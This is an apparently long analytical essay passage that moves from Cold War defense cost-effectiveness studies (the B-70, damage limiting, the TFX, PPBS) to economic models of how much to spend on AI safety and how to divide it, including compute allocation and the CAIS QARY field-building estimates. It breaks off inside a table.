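Payne (2010), in *How Much is Enough?*, objects to measuring deterrence by the number of targets that surviving weapons can threaten. The objection is strong because destruction is a proxy for deterrence. A Soviet leader might fear losing the army or control of the country more than losing another ten cities. But those who wanted more missiles had no better evidence that 3,000 would deter an attack that 1,000 would not.

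### The B-70 bomber

The B-70 was a planned bomber that would fly at three times the speed of sound, above 70,000 feet. It was a great advance on the B-52 as an aircraft, but it did badly when McNamara's staff compared it with other ways of destroying the same targets.

Missiles would reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour and destroy most important targets hours before a B-70 arrived. A Soviet missile could also hit the bomber on its runway with perhaps 15 minutes' warning. Height and speed no longer gave much protection in the air. In 1960 a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 spy plane at about 70,000 feet, and the B-70 was poorly designed for flying low under radar. A full force would cost about $10 billion. President Kennedy told Congress in March 1961 that American missiles made the full program "unnecessary and economically unjustifiable", and kept only prototype development.

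The Air Force answered that a bomber's crew, unlike a missile, could turn back after takeoff, look for targets that had moved and attack those the missiles had missed. In 1962 it renamed the aircraft the RS-70, for reconnaissance and strike. McNamara replied that no available radar could pick out such targets at the bomber's height and speed, let alone in time for the crew to attack them. The House Armed Services Committee threatened to order the Air Force to spend nearly $500 million on the bomber, but Kennedy persuaded the committee's chairman to back down. The Air Force ended up with two prototypes.

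The analysts were right about Soviet air defenses, and the Air Force itself trained its B-52 crews to fly low to avoid them. But the comparison overrated one of the alternatives to the B-70. McNamara had argued that B-52s could fire a new missile called Skybolt from outside the Soviet defenses, but he canceled it in December 1962 after rising costs and failed tests. If the case against the B-70 had rested on Skybolt alone, the Pentagon would have given up one unproven weapon for another. The case held because Minuteman and Polaris worked.

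### The cost of defense and the cost of overcoming it

Bombers and missiles could deter a war, but they could not protect Americans if deterrence failed. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, asked Kent, by then a brigadier general, to study everything that might limit the damage. The resulting report, the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), compared shelters, missile defenses, bomber defenses and American missiles aimed at Soviet missiles that had not yet been launched. It measured the share of the population and industry that would survive.

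Shelters against radioactive fallout were the best first purchase. In an attack on American cities by 400 missiles, a full program costing $5.8 billion would raise the share of the population that survived from 30% to 52%. Adding blast shelters in the 22 largest metropolitan areas would bring the total cost to $16.2 billion and survival to 58%. Extending them to the 100 largest would bring the total cost to $22.4 billion and survival to 60%. The report gave an average cost of $0.75 billion per percentage point for this largest program. The last two points would cost $3.1 billion each, about four times the average, so the average greatly understates the cost of the final expansion.

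The report put fallout shelters first, then preferred missile defense to blast shelters because it saved about as many people per dollar and also protected industry. Missile defense had to be paired with bomber defenses around the same cities, because otherwise the Soviets would send bombers to the cities that had only missile defenses.

Kent's team then accounted for a Soviet response. It estimated how much the United States would have to spend on shelters and defenses to cancel the effect of one more Soviet missile, and compared that with the missile's cost of about $25 million.

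| Share of US industry to be kept intact | US cost to offset one more missile | Multiple of the missile's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 3.2 |
| 60% | $140 million | 5.6 |
| 70% | $260 million | 10.4 |
| 80% | $500 million | 20 |

The Soviets could keep up for a fraction of what the United States was spending. A defense that looked worthwhile against a fixed attack could therefore leave the country much poorer and no safer after the enemy reacted.

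Kent's memoir states the conclusion strongly, claiming that a larger attack could overwhelm any such investment at less expense. The January 1964 figures are more mixed. Once the United States could also destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, offsetting each extra dollar of Soviet spending cost about 90 cents if the Soviets grouped three missiles at each site. If they put one at each site, the cost rose to between $1.80 and $3, depending on how much industry had to survive. The Soviets could keep the cost advantage by spreading out their missiles or putting them on submarines. So the conclusion depended on the prudent but uncertain assumption that the Soviets would plan well.

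McNamara found the study useful enough to order a larger one, for which the services and the civil defense office supplied estimates. The Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) added interceptor aircraft and defenses against submarines. It compared all of them by the cost of offsetting another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. It also tested how much errors mattered. A 50% change in the cost of one kind of bomber defense could completely alter the best mix of the two kinds, but the total cost of bomber defense changed by less than 20%, so the total was more reliable than the mix. The prices of Soviet weapons were less reliable because they were based on what American manufacturers would have charged.

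Neither study specified how much McNamara should spend. The January report described the total as "a matter of judgment" and treated only how to divide the money as a technical problem. McNamara later rejected the most ambitious program for limiting damage in a draft memorandum to President Johnson, calling it very expensive and probably infeasible. In his memoir, Kent credits the study with shifting policy toward forces that could survive and strike back, and with laying the foundation for arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit their missile defenses.

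### TFX and the limits of a common mission

Critics of McNamara's Pentagon most often cite the TFX, later called the F-111. In 1961 McNamara ordered the Air Force and Navy to share a new fighter-bomber, expecting to save about $1 billion. The Air Force wanted a heavy aircraft that could fly low and fast into enemy territory. The Navy wanted one that was light enough for carriers, could circle for hours, and could shoot down bombers at long range. In 1962 McNamara overruled the officers who preferred Boeing's design and chose the one from General Dynamics, partly because its two versions shared more parts. The Navy version turned out too heavy, and its program ended in 1968. The Air Force version had a troubled start and cost much more than planned, but it served for decades.

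Enthoven and Smith replied that the systems analysis staff had almost nothing to do with the TFX. Federal auditors who examined the choice of contractor found no written cost study behind McNamara's judgment. The failure is poor evidence against careful analysis, since nobody had done any, but it is evidence against assuming that two jobs are the same because they share a label. Wohlstetter's four systems all sent the same bombers to the same targets, but the TFX's two missions, a raid deep into Eastern Europe and a patrol over the fleet, needed different aircraft.

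### Rickover and the Navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, attacked the method itself. McNamara had decided to build the carrier *John F. Kennedy* with oil-fired boilers because nuclear power cost more and its military benefits were hard to quantify. Rickover told a House subcommittee in 1966 that he had no more faith in social scientists who tried to quantify military effectiveness than in numerologists. He said the American colonists would never have revolted against George III if they had decided on the basis of cost-effectiveness.

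His practical complaint was that studies gave too little weight to anything that was hard to put a dollar value on. A nuclear carrier does not have to wait for an oil tanker, and an admiral may value that freedom most in a crisis nobody has modeled. Enthoven's side answered that the extra money for reactors could buy other ships or aircraft. Someone who refuses to compare these options still chooses between them, but doesn't show the reasons for the choice.

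McNamara later approved nuclear power for the next class of carriers, after engineers designed a ship with two long-lasting reactors instead of the eight on the *Enterprise*. Rickover got the ships he wanted, but partly because the costs had changed. His criticism of the method is most useful as a warning that an analysis can leave out important benefits. An analyst can respond to that warning by listing the benefits that have no price and asking how large they would have to be to change the decision.

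### Who gets to decide

Many officers thought the real purpose of the analysis was to move power from the services to the secretary's civilian staff. In 1963 Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, wrote that he was alarmed by the "tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual. Generals resented being questioned about how to fight by young analysts with no combat experience, and the Vietnam War made the resentment worse.

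Kent describes a typical dispute from the mid- to late 1960s, when three analysts from the secretary's office visited the headquarters that planned nuclear strikes and wrote a critical report on its assumptions. They recommended creating a group to review the planning. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, believed they wanted the review to show that the officers were incompetent, so that the secretary could take over the planning. Because of such fears, the two sides could end up fighting over who controlled the answer to a technical question, like how many bombers would get through.

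The charge is largely true, but the defenders did not see it as an objection. Congress had already given the secretary authority over the services, most recently in a 1958 law. Without staff who could check the services' claims, the secretary had little choice but to accept their requests or divide the money by habit. The Air Force received nearly half of the defense budget in 1959 and never more than 39% after 1965, by Kent's count. Analysis was only one reason for the shift, since Vietnam also drew money to the Army.

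The services learned to use the same tools, and Kent later headed the Air Force's studies and analysis office. Having the same tools improved the debate when each side had to show its assumptions, but it also meant every service had a staff that could produce numbers for its favorite weapon.

### The system leaves the Pentagon

In August 1965 President Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's budgeting system. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who became its best-known critic, argued in *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969) that the Pentagon had started with unusual advantages. A small group of able people had studied defense problems at RAND for years before 1961, and McNamara understood their work and wanted to use it. A welfare or farm agency had few such people and often no agreement about its goals.

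The agencies had to sort everything they did into programs and forecast its costs and effects. Staff filled in large numbers of forms that few decision-makers read. Wildavsky thought this damaged the reputation of good analysis, and recommended separating analysis from the yearly budget so that analysts could spend their time on a few important questions.

Charles Schultze, who had been Johnson's budget director, defended the effort in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He argued that politicians would always bargain over values, but could bargain better if someone made the case for efficiency and showed what each option would achieve. This is a good defense of analysis, but it doesn't answer Wildavsky's objection to the requirement to analyze everything on a budget timetable. The Nixon administration dropped that requirement for civilian agencies in 1971. The Pentagon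 kept its system, with changes, and in 2024 a commission created by Congress recommended replacing it.

### Cost per effect in 2026

The old argument has returned under the name cost per effect. The Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, promoted the idea in 2020, and *Beyond the Missile* (Schuh, 2026) makes a fuller case for it. Erik Schuh, an Air Force operations analyst, thinks the Pentagon still compares aircraft and ships too often by range, speed or price. A missile that is 10% more lethal may add nothing if the aircraft's sensors can't find the target. The comparison should therefore cover a whole campaign, including all the supporting forces.

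The main example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which one raid used 41 conventional aircraft, including escorts and jammers, against 8 targets. Over the same period, 20 F-117 stealth aircraft struck 28 targets. That is about 5.1 aircraft per target for the conventional force and 0.7 for the F-117s, a sevenfold difference that could easily make up for the stealth plane's higher price.

In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that F-117 bombs had hit their targets 41% to 60% of the time, not the 80% the Pentagon had reported. But even if the F-117s destroyed only half of their 28 targets, they still used fewer than a third as many aircraft per target as the conventional raid.

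Campaigns are much harder to compare than raids. Schuh proposes using fast, simple models to search millions of possible forces, then testing the most promising in a detailed simulation. AI tools would help commanders explore options that neither kind of model covers. The initial search is risky because any model overrates some forces, and selecting the highest scores tends to pick them out. The detailed simulation can reveal some of these errors, but only if it does not share the assumptions behind them.

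Schuh accepts that nobody can calculate how much an aircraft deters compared with a carrier, and leaves such questions to human judgment. He is more optimistic about modeling fighting power, and argues that a model only has to be better than the current process. That is a fair test, but the Pentagon can rarely apply it because most planned campaigns never happen. Schuh also wants the secretary's office to set common assumptions and settle disputes among the services. This resembles the role of McNamara's staff, whom some officers disliked.

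### Conditions for a useful comparison

The successful studies compared different ways of doing one job. Wohlstetter could say which basing system was cheaper because each had to destroy the same targets. The TFX had two jobs, and a carrier has several, so any single measure of their effect would leave something out.

The analysts also knew a good deal about the technology. The B-47 was already flying, and engineers had measured its range and fuel use. Nuclear tests had shown what a bomb of a given size would do to a building. Estimates were much less reliable for new technology, such as Skybolt or the missile defenses in Kent's study.

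Analysts could model the effects of weapons because those effects were mostly physical, such as bombers surviving on a runway or factories being destroyed. The best studies also modeled how the opponent would react. Overseas bases and missile defenses would both have looked much better if the studies had ignored the Soviet response.

Useful comparisons depended as much on large differences between options as on good models. Air refueling cost 3.2 times as much as ground refueling, and offsetting a Soviet missile could cost 20 times as much as building one. Analysts could be wrong by a wide margin and still rank such options correctly. Someone also had to be able to act on the results, as the Air Force did with its bases and McNamara did with the B-70.

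Some evaluation work in AI safety comes close to meeting these conditions. If three teams offer to look for the same kind of flaw in the same model, a funder can give each a small trial, compare the serious flaws they find, and ignore differences too small to trust. Alignment research is further from meeting the conditions because nobody yet knows which methods will work on much more capable systems, so choosing between two untested approaches is more like choosing between the B-70 and Skybolt than between two ways of refueling a B-47.

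## How much to spend on AI safety and how to divide it

A small trial can help a funder choose between two teams looking for the same flaw, but it can't show whether AI safety research as a whole deserves $2 billion a year or $200 billion. Economists have a rule for deciding how much to spend in total, and since 2025 several have tried to apply it to AI safety using numerical estimates.

### When to stop spending

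A budget is the right size when one more dollar would reduce expected losses by one dollar. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion. The first $1 billion of research cuts the probability by 0.4 points, the second by 0.2, the third by 0.1 and the fourth by 0.05. A government should stop after the third, because the fourth would return only $500 million, even though all four together would return $7.5 billion on $4 billion of spending.

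Let x be the spending, R(x) the probability of catastrophe after that spending, and V the loss from a catastrophe in dollars. The total cost to society is x + R(x)V, which is lowest where −R′(x)V = 1. The left side is the reduction in risk from the last dollar, multiplied by the loss. If even the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the best budget is zero.

Enthoven's staff used similar logic to defend a limit on the number of Minuteman missiles, but they never put a dollar value on deterrence. For AI risk, economists have proposed a value for V.

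### A price on a risk to everyone

Hitch and McKean doubted that any general figure for the value of a life could be valid. US agencies now use a figure of about $10 million, called the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It applies to small risks spread over many people. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

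*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies a value of $10 million per life to AI risk. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output (about $85,000 per person). Because the spending would protect decades of remaining life, people could spread it over 20 years, at about 6% of output a year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

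Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3% gave up about 4% of GDP. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The amount people will pay also may not rise in proportion to the risk, because someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a risk 100 times as large.

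The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much to spend, Jones needed a curve for R(x). In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's control. Research can reduce the other half, and each full year's worth of GDP spent on it halves what remains:

R(x) = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^x, with x in years of GDP.

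Jones reports that the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That figure falls to 5.9% if research can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. In 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

The baseline result fails the basic rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a unit mismatch in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period, and the equation compares the two without converting them.

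With the units matched, the best budget in the baseline is zero. Spending a year of GDP costs $85,000 per person and reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

The $100,000 figure still holds after this correction, as does the broader point that governments can justify spending on catastrophic risk by their ordinary methods. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make that case without appealing to the value of future generations. They argue that such an appeal would justify reducing risk even when that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, a policy democratic governments cannot adopt. But placing a high value on safety justifies spending only if the spending reduces risk.

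### Lives at $5,000 each

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) shared Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A commenter objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, roughly 2,000 times less than $10 million, so the same money would save far more lives, and with much more certainty, if it went to global health. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was doing a standard government cost-benefit analysis that counts American lives over the next 20 years.

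Both are right, because willingness to pay and the best alternative use of money apply to different decisions. A government deciding whether its citizens should give up some consumption for safety can use the $10 million. A donor who has already decided to give the money away has to compare AI safety with the best alternative donation.

The two tests require very different reductions in risk. At $10 million a life, $1 billion of safety spending has to save 100 expected lives. Among 340 million Americans, that means cutting the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.00003 percentage points. At $5,000 a life, charities would save 200,000 people with the same $1 billion. To match that by protecting 8 billion people, safety spending would have to cut the probability by 0.0025 percentage points, about 85 times as much.

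The donor's bar would be easier to meet if much more money went to global health, because the cheapest programs would run out of people to help. No charity could save lives at $5,000 each with a budget of several percent of US GDP. But $5,000 per life is a reasonable comparison for a foundation deciding how to spend its next $10 million.

### How much risk is worth taking

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) examines how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In its model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and discounts future welfare by 3% a year chooses between two options. In the first, humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, AI runs the economy and consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is some chance that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies immediately.

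The highest extinction risk the planner would accept depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can rise without limit, and the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, welfare has a ceiling. A society already close to that ceiling would gain little from becoming vastly richer compared with what it would lose through extinction, so the planner would accept only a 0.28% chance. At 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

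How close people already are to the ceiling also depends on how much they are assumed to consume relative to the minimum that keeps a person alive. Growiec and Prettner's published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make sense if a person could survive on about $1 a year. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%. The finding that growth isn't worth much risk to a rich society still holds, but the exact limit depends heavily on this assumption.

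Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk of extinction if AI development could not be stopped. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up about a quarter of consumption to remove even a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance 50 years later. They conclude that the world underinvests in safety research on a "colossal" scale.

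That conclusion depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which they don't model. They estimate what it would be worth to remove the risk completely, but no one can buy that. Similarly, a patient who would give up nearly everything for a cure can still be right to refuse an expensive drug that doesn't work.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

Safety research needs computing power, or compute, as well as money. AI companies also use compute to train new models and to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of these two uses should be reduced to free compute for safety research.

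Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models one company over 18 months of very fast progress, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the top experts. The company begins with 50% of its compute in capability research (making models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. If it keeps those shares, the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

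A regulator then tries to reduce the risk under two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability can be delayed by more than 12 months. If the regulator takes compute only from customers and holds the shares constant, safety research gets 14.8% of the compute and customers keep 35.2%. Customers lose over a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of the value, because they are assumed to give up their least valuable uses first. The probability of catastrophe falls to about 58%.

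Changing the shares over time lowers the probability to 51% with the same budget. Safety research starts with more than a third of the compute and drops back to 5% by the midpoint of the advance in capability. Safety knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. Early research also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

Taking compute from capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point at this budget. Which source is better depends on whether customers can immediately use the chips that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months. If they can, any delay harms them substantially, so it is better to take compute from customers now. If they can't, delay does them little harm, and the company should take compute from capability research too. In Gan's baseline, the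 first case applies if customers could use at least 63.5% of all compute at that point.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, in which case extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's stock market filing, at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so it overstates capability research's share, which could be above or below 64%.

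The fall from 75% to 51% is a conditional scenario, not a forecast. If the starting probability is 25%, the same method lowers it to 14%, but the advice about where to take the compute from doesn't change. So that advice is more reliable than the probabilities, though it still depends on how customers value services and how much each chip speeds up research.

### What a dollar removes

All three models depend on how much risk a dollar or a chip removes, a number nobody has measured. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is also a judgment, based on the AI Futures Project's example. Growiec and Prettner leave the number out.

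The table below shows how the best budget in Jones's baseline changes when research is ten times less effective, or ten or a hundred times more effective. The last column corrects the units.

| Spending that halves the removable risk | Best yearly spending, original equation | Best yearly spending, units matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of GDP | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year of GDP (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
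| A tenth of a year's GDP | 5.2% of GDP | 2.0% of GDP |
| A hundredth of a year's GDP | 0.9% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP |

With the units matched, making research ten times as effective raises the best budget from zero to 2% of GDP, or about $580 billion a year in the United States. Another tenfold increase in effectiveness lowers the best budget to about $160 billion, because that smaller sum is then enough to remove nearly all the removable risk. So a funder who learns that safety research works better than expected should not always spend more on it.

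The other two models are just as sensitive to how effective safety research is. By Growiec and Prettner's formula, a program that cut a 10% risk to 9% would be worth about 19% of consumption a year, but one that cut it to 9.9% would be worth only 2%. Gan tests safety research at a quarter of its baseline productivity, with the same underlying dangers. The probability of catastrophe is then 97.9% with the company's original shares of compute, and nearly tripling safety's share lowers it only to 96.8%. If productivity is below about a sixth of the baseline, taking compute from capability research reduces risk less than taking the same amount from customers, because the company spends longer at each dangerous stage and learns too little in the extra time.

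A tenfold error is easy to make here. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that there are limits to how much problems differ in how easily money can solve them. But a hundredfold range includes both a budget of zero and one of $580 billion. The essay also allows that some problems may be unsolvable at any price, and some researchers fear that alignment is one of them, at least with current training methods.

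Jones's curve is also weak at the scale where funders work. A year of US GDP is about $29 trillion, more than 15,000 times what philanthropies expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Nobody has experience with research on that scale, so a guess about what $29 trillion would achieve is a poor guide to what the next $1 billion would achieve. The curve is also nearly straight at the start, which means the first billion reduces risk barely more than the thousandth. In a young field, the first billion might pay for the most obvious experiments and achieve far more. If the first $10 billion cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the reduction would be worth $340 billion to Americans at $10 million a life, even if spending a whole year of GDP would not be worthwhile.

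Researchers have tried to estimate the missing number. A project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed a model of what extra resources for AI safety would achieve. Estimating the model's parameters was to be a major part of the work, drawing on existing forecasts, the record of past attempts to prepare for future problems, and expert judgment. These sources can narrow the range of estimates, but AI safety experts have to make judgments about a kind of catastrophe they have never seen.

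A funder can also ask how effective a grant would have to be to compete with global health charities. The two advisers thought that a $10 million grant would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 and 0.001 percentage points. At $5,000 a life, the charities could save 2,000 people with that money, so the grant has to cut the probability by 0.000025 percentage points to match them. The pessimistic adviser's estimate is 40 times higher than that. The grant therefore beats global health on either estimate, but which estimate is right could easily decide whether it beats another safety grant.

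This test can rule out weak grants, but it is too easy to pass when 8 billion lives are at stake. Anyone can claim a figure of 0.001%, and no experiment will show that the true figure was 0.00001%. It could even be negative, if the research speeds up AI development. As well as checking that the number is large enough, a funder should ask for the steps behind the estimate, such as who would use the result and what they would do differently.

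### Dividing a fixed budget

Most funders control only their own budgets, not the whole field's, but they can use the same logic to divide what they have. If the last dollar spent on one research direction does more good than the last dollar spent on another, they should move money to the first until the last dollar does equal good in both.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between two research directions with diminishing returns. Measured in hundredths of a percentage point, spending x million dollars on the first cuts some risk by 4√x, and spending y million on the second cuts it by 3√y. The marginal returns are 2/√x and 1.5/√y. They are equal when the funder spends $64 million on the first and $36 million on the second, and another $1 million on either one would then cut the risk by about 0.25 hundredths of a point.

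| First direction | Second direction | Total reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100M | $0 | 0.40 points |
| $64M | $36M | 0.50 points |
| $50M | $50M | 0.49 points |
| $36M | $64M | 0.48 points |

Putting everything into the better direction loses a fifth of the possible benefit. The exact split matters much less, since a funder who divided the money but mistook the worse direction for the better one would still achieve 96% of the best result. When two directions are about equally promising, it makes little sense to spend months working out which is slightly better.

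The split matters more when the two directions differ greatly in effectiveness. With returns of this shape, the best split is proportional to the square of each direction's effectiveness. If the first direction were ten times as effective as the second, it should get 100 times as much money, or $99 million of the $100 million. An even split would then lose nearly a quarter of the benefit. Gan derives the same rule for dividing compute among three uses.

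A funder should divide its money according to the total that everyone spends on each direction. If other funders have already put $64 million into the first direction, a new funder with $36 million should give all of it to the second, even though it thinks the first is more promising. This holds only if the other funders don't change their plans in response. If they had planned to support the second direction and now withdraw, the new grant mostly replaces their money.

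Funders also divide their money over time. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, they should favor early work and risks that might come early, because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive and more people will probably work on it later. If dangerous AI is 20 years away, today's research will be a small part of a much larger effort, and diminishing returns will make it less important, but if it is two years away, today's research may be most of the research done before it arrives. Gan's regulator also spends early, though for different reasons.

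Early spending can fund long projects as well as short ones. The Future of Life Institute abstract suggests direct work on safety in case human-level AI comes soon, and theory and building up the field in case it is distant. A funder who is unsure when it will come can fund some of each, multiplying each project's benefit by the probability that it will be finished in time and then applying the equal-return rule.

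### Directions that fail together

The benefits of two research directions often depend on each other, but the calculation above adds them as if they didn't. Suppose one working safety method would be enough to prevent a disaster, and a funder supports two methods that each have a 50% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 75%.

Now suppose both methods rely on reading a model's written reasoning to find out what it plans to do, and there is a 60% chance that the reasoning reflects its plans accurately enough to be useful. If it does, each method has an independent five in six chance of working. If it doesn't, both fail. Each method still works half the time, but the chance that at least one works is only about 58%, so the second method adds about 8 percentage points instead of 25.

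A less promising method might add more. One that doesn't depend on written reasoning and has only a 30% chance of working would raise the total from 50% to 65%. Any independent method with more than a 17% chance would be a better addition than the second 50% method. A funder who ranks proposals one at a time and picks the top two would choose both 50% methods instead.

McNamara could afford to cancel Skybolt because Minuteman and Polaris were independent of it in this sense.

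Funders rarely know these probabilities, but they can ask each applicant what would have to be true for the project to succeed, and look for answers that several applicants give. Some shared assumptions aren't scientific. For example, if developers won't adopt any method that slows down their models, ten independent methods that do so will all fail. The next grant might then do more good by reducing the slowdown from one of those methods than by funding another.

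### Paying to find out

Sometimes a funder can pay to learn one of the unknown numbers. Suppose a $20 million program has a 30% chance of working and would be worth $50 million to the funder if it worked. The expected benefit is $15 million, which is less than the cost, so the funder should turn the program down. But if a $1 million pilot could show for certain whether the program would work, the funder should pay for the pilot. The funder would have a 30% chance of learning that the program works and gaining $30 million from it, which is worth $9 million on average, or $8 million after paying for the pilot.

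A real pilot can give the wrong result. If this one is right 80% of the time, whether the program is good or bad, a positive result raises the chance of success from 30% to 63%. That is enough to justify the program, and the pilot is still worth $3.4 million after its cost. If the pilot is right only 60% of the time, a positive result raises the chance to 39%. The program's expected benefit is then $19.6 million, just below its $20 million cost. The funder would reject the program whatever the result, so the $1 million pilot would have no value.

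Waiting can also reduce the value of success. If that value fell from $50 million to $40 million, even the perfect pilot would be worth only $5 million. A funder who expects powerful AI within a few years may do better to start a promising program immediately and use staged grants to keep the option of stopping.

Information is valuable only if it could change the decision, and the most important unknown isn't always the one to study. Gan tests this by having the regulator choose fixed shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. In the worst of the 13 possibilities for how it works, the probability of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be with full knowledge.

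Finding out in advance whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce that gap, because low productivity makes every plan work less well but, in the cases Gan tested, barely changes the best plan. Finding out whether safety research also speeds up capability research would close the gap completely. If it does, extra safety work causes less delay and customers lose less, so the regulator can justify more of it.

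The result depends on the budget being fixed. A government deciding whether to spend 2% of GDP or nothing needs to know how productive safety research is. A funder who has already set aside $100 million may learn more from asking whether a safety method also makes models more capable.

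## Comparing AI safety programs by research-years per dollar

Some AI safety funding pays for programs that bring new people into the field or persuade established researchers to work on safety. A funder choosing among these programs might have to compare a fellowship for high school students with a party at a conference. The Center for AI Safety (2023), a nonprofit that runs several such programs, commissioned models to help with these choices and introduced them in *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs*. The Center described the models as a starting point for discussion.

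### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist does the work now, at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of keeping AI models reliable on inputs designed to fool them. A year of other research can count for more or less than one QARY, depending on seven factors.

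| Factor | Weights in the models |
|---|---|
| Research time | 1 for a year of 2,000 hours |
| Type of researcher | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | 1 for the average machine learning researcher |
| Relevance of the topic | From 0 for topics with little bearing on safety to 100 for the most relevant |
| Productivity | 1 at the peak of a career, about 0.5 midway through a PhD |
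| Delay | Each year of delay makes research worth 20% less |
| Chance of staying in AI | Falls over a career |

The modelers multiply the seven factors together for each moment of a participant's career and add up the results over 60 years. They do this once with the program and once without it. The difference between the two totals is the program's counterfactual impact in QARYs.

The Center chose this unit because the probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. A funder can at least count a program's participants and look up what they work on. But work by politicians and military leaders counts as zero, which the Center considers the unit's most important limitation.

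### How a $5,200 party produced 150 research-years

The highest-rated program was a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The Center for AI Safety shows how the estimate changed as the modelers added each group of factors.

The modelers began with about 300 attendees. As a placeholder for the event's effect, they assumed that each attendee would do research for 60 years and that the event would raise the relevance of that research by 0.01. This gives 0.6 QARYs per person and 180 in total. They then weighted the attendees by type. A professor counts as ten scientists, so the average attendee counted as 2.2 scientists, and the total rose to about 400.

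Next they replaced the placeholder with an estimate of how much the event changed people's research. A reader who went through the code found that average relevance rose from 0.206 to 0.257, an increase of about five times the placeholder. This brought the total to 2,100. Finally, they adjusted for productivity, people leaving the field and delay, and the total fell to 150. Most of this drop comes from the discount for delay. At 20% a year, 60 years of steady research are worth about 4.5 years of research today.

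300 attendees × 2.2 scientists each × a 0.051 rise in relevance × 4.3 discounted years comes to roughly 150 QARYs. The event cost $5,200, so the rate is 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

That is half a QARY for each attendee, and the organizers counted anyone they thought had stayed for more than five minutes. The reader who checked the code found this surprising, but it's less strange as an average. A rise of about 0.05 across 400 people is equivalent to a one in five chance that a single attendee moves from irrelevant work to a topic with a weight of 100. So nearly the whole benefit could come from the chance of one such move, even though it probably wouldn't happen.

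The reader also noticed that the code seemed to divide the total effect among 400 attendees, although simulated attendance averaged 312. If this is a mistake, the published benefit is about a fifth too low. The error would matter little, though, because nobody knows whether the event changed anyone's research.

### A 6,000-fold spread

The table shows six of the programs, along with a direct grant that the modelers used for comparison. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

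| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | $209,000 |
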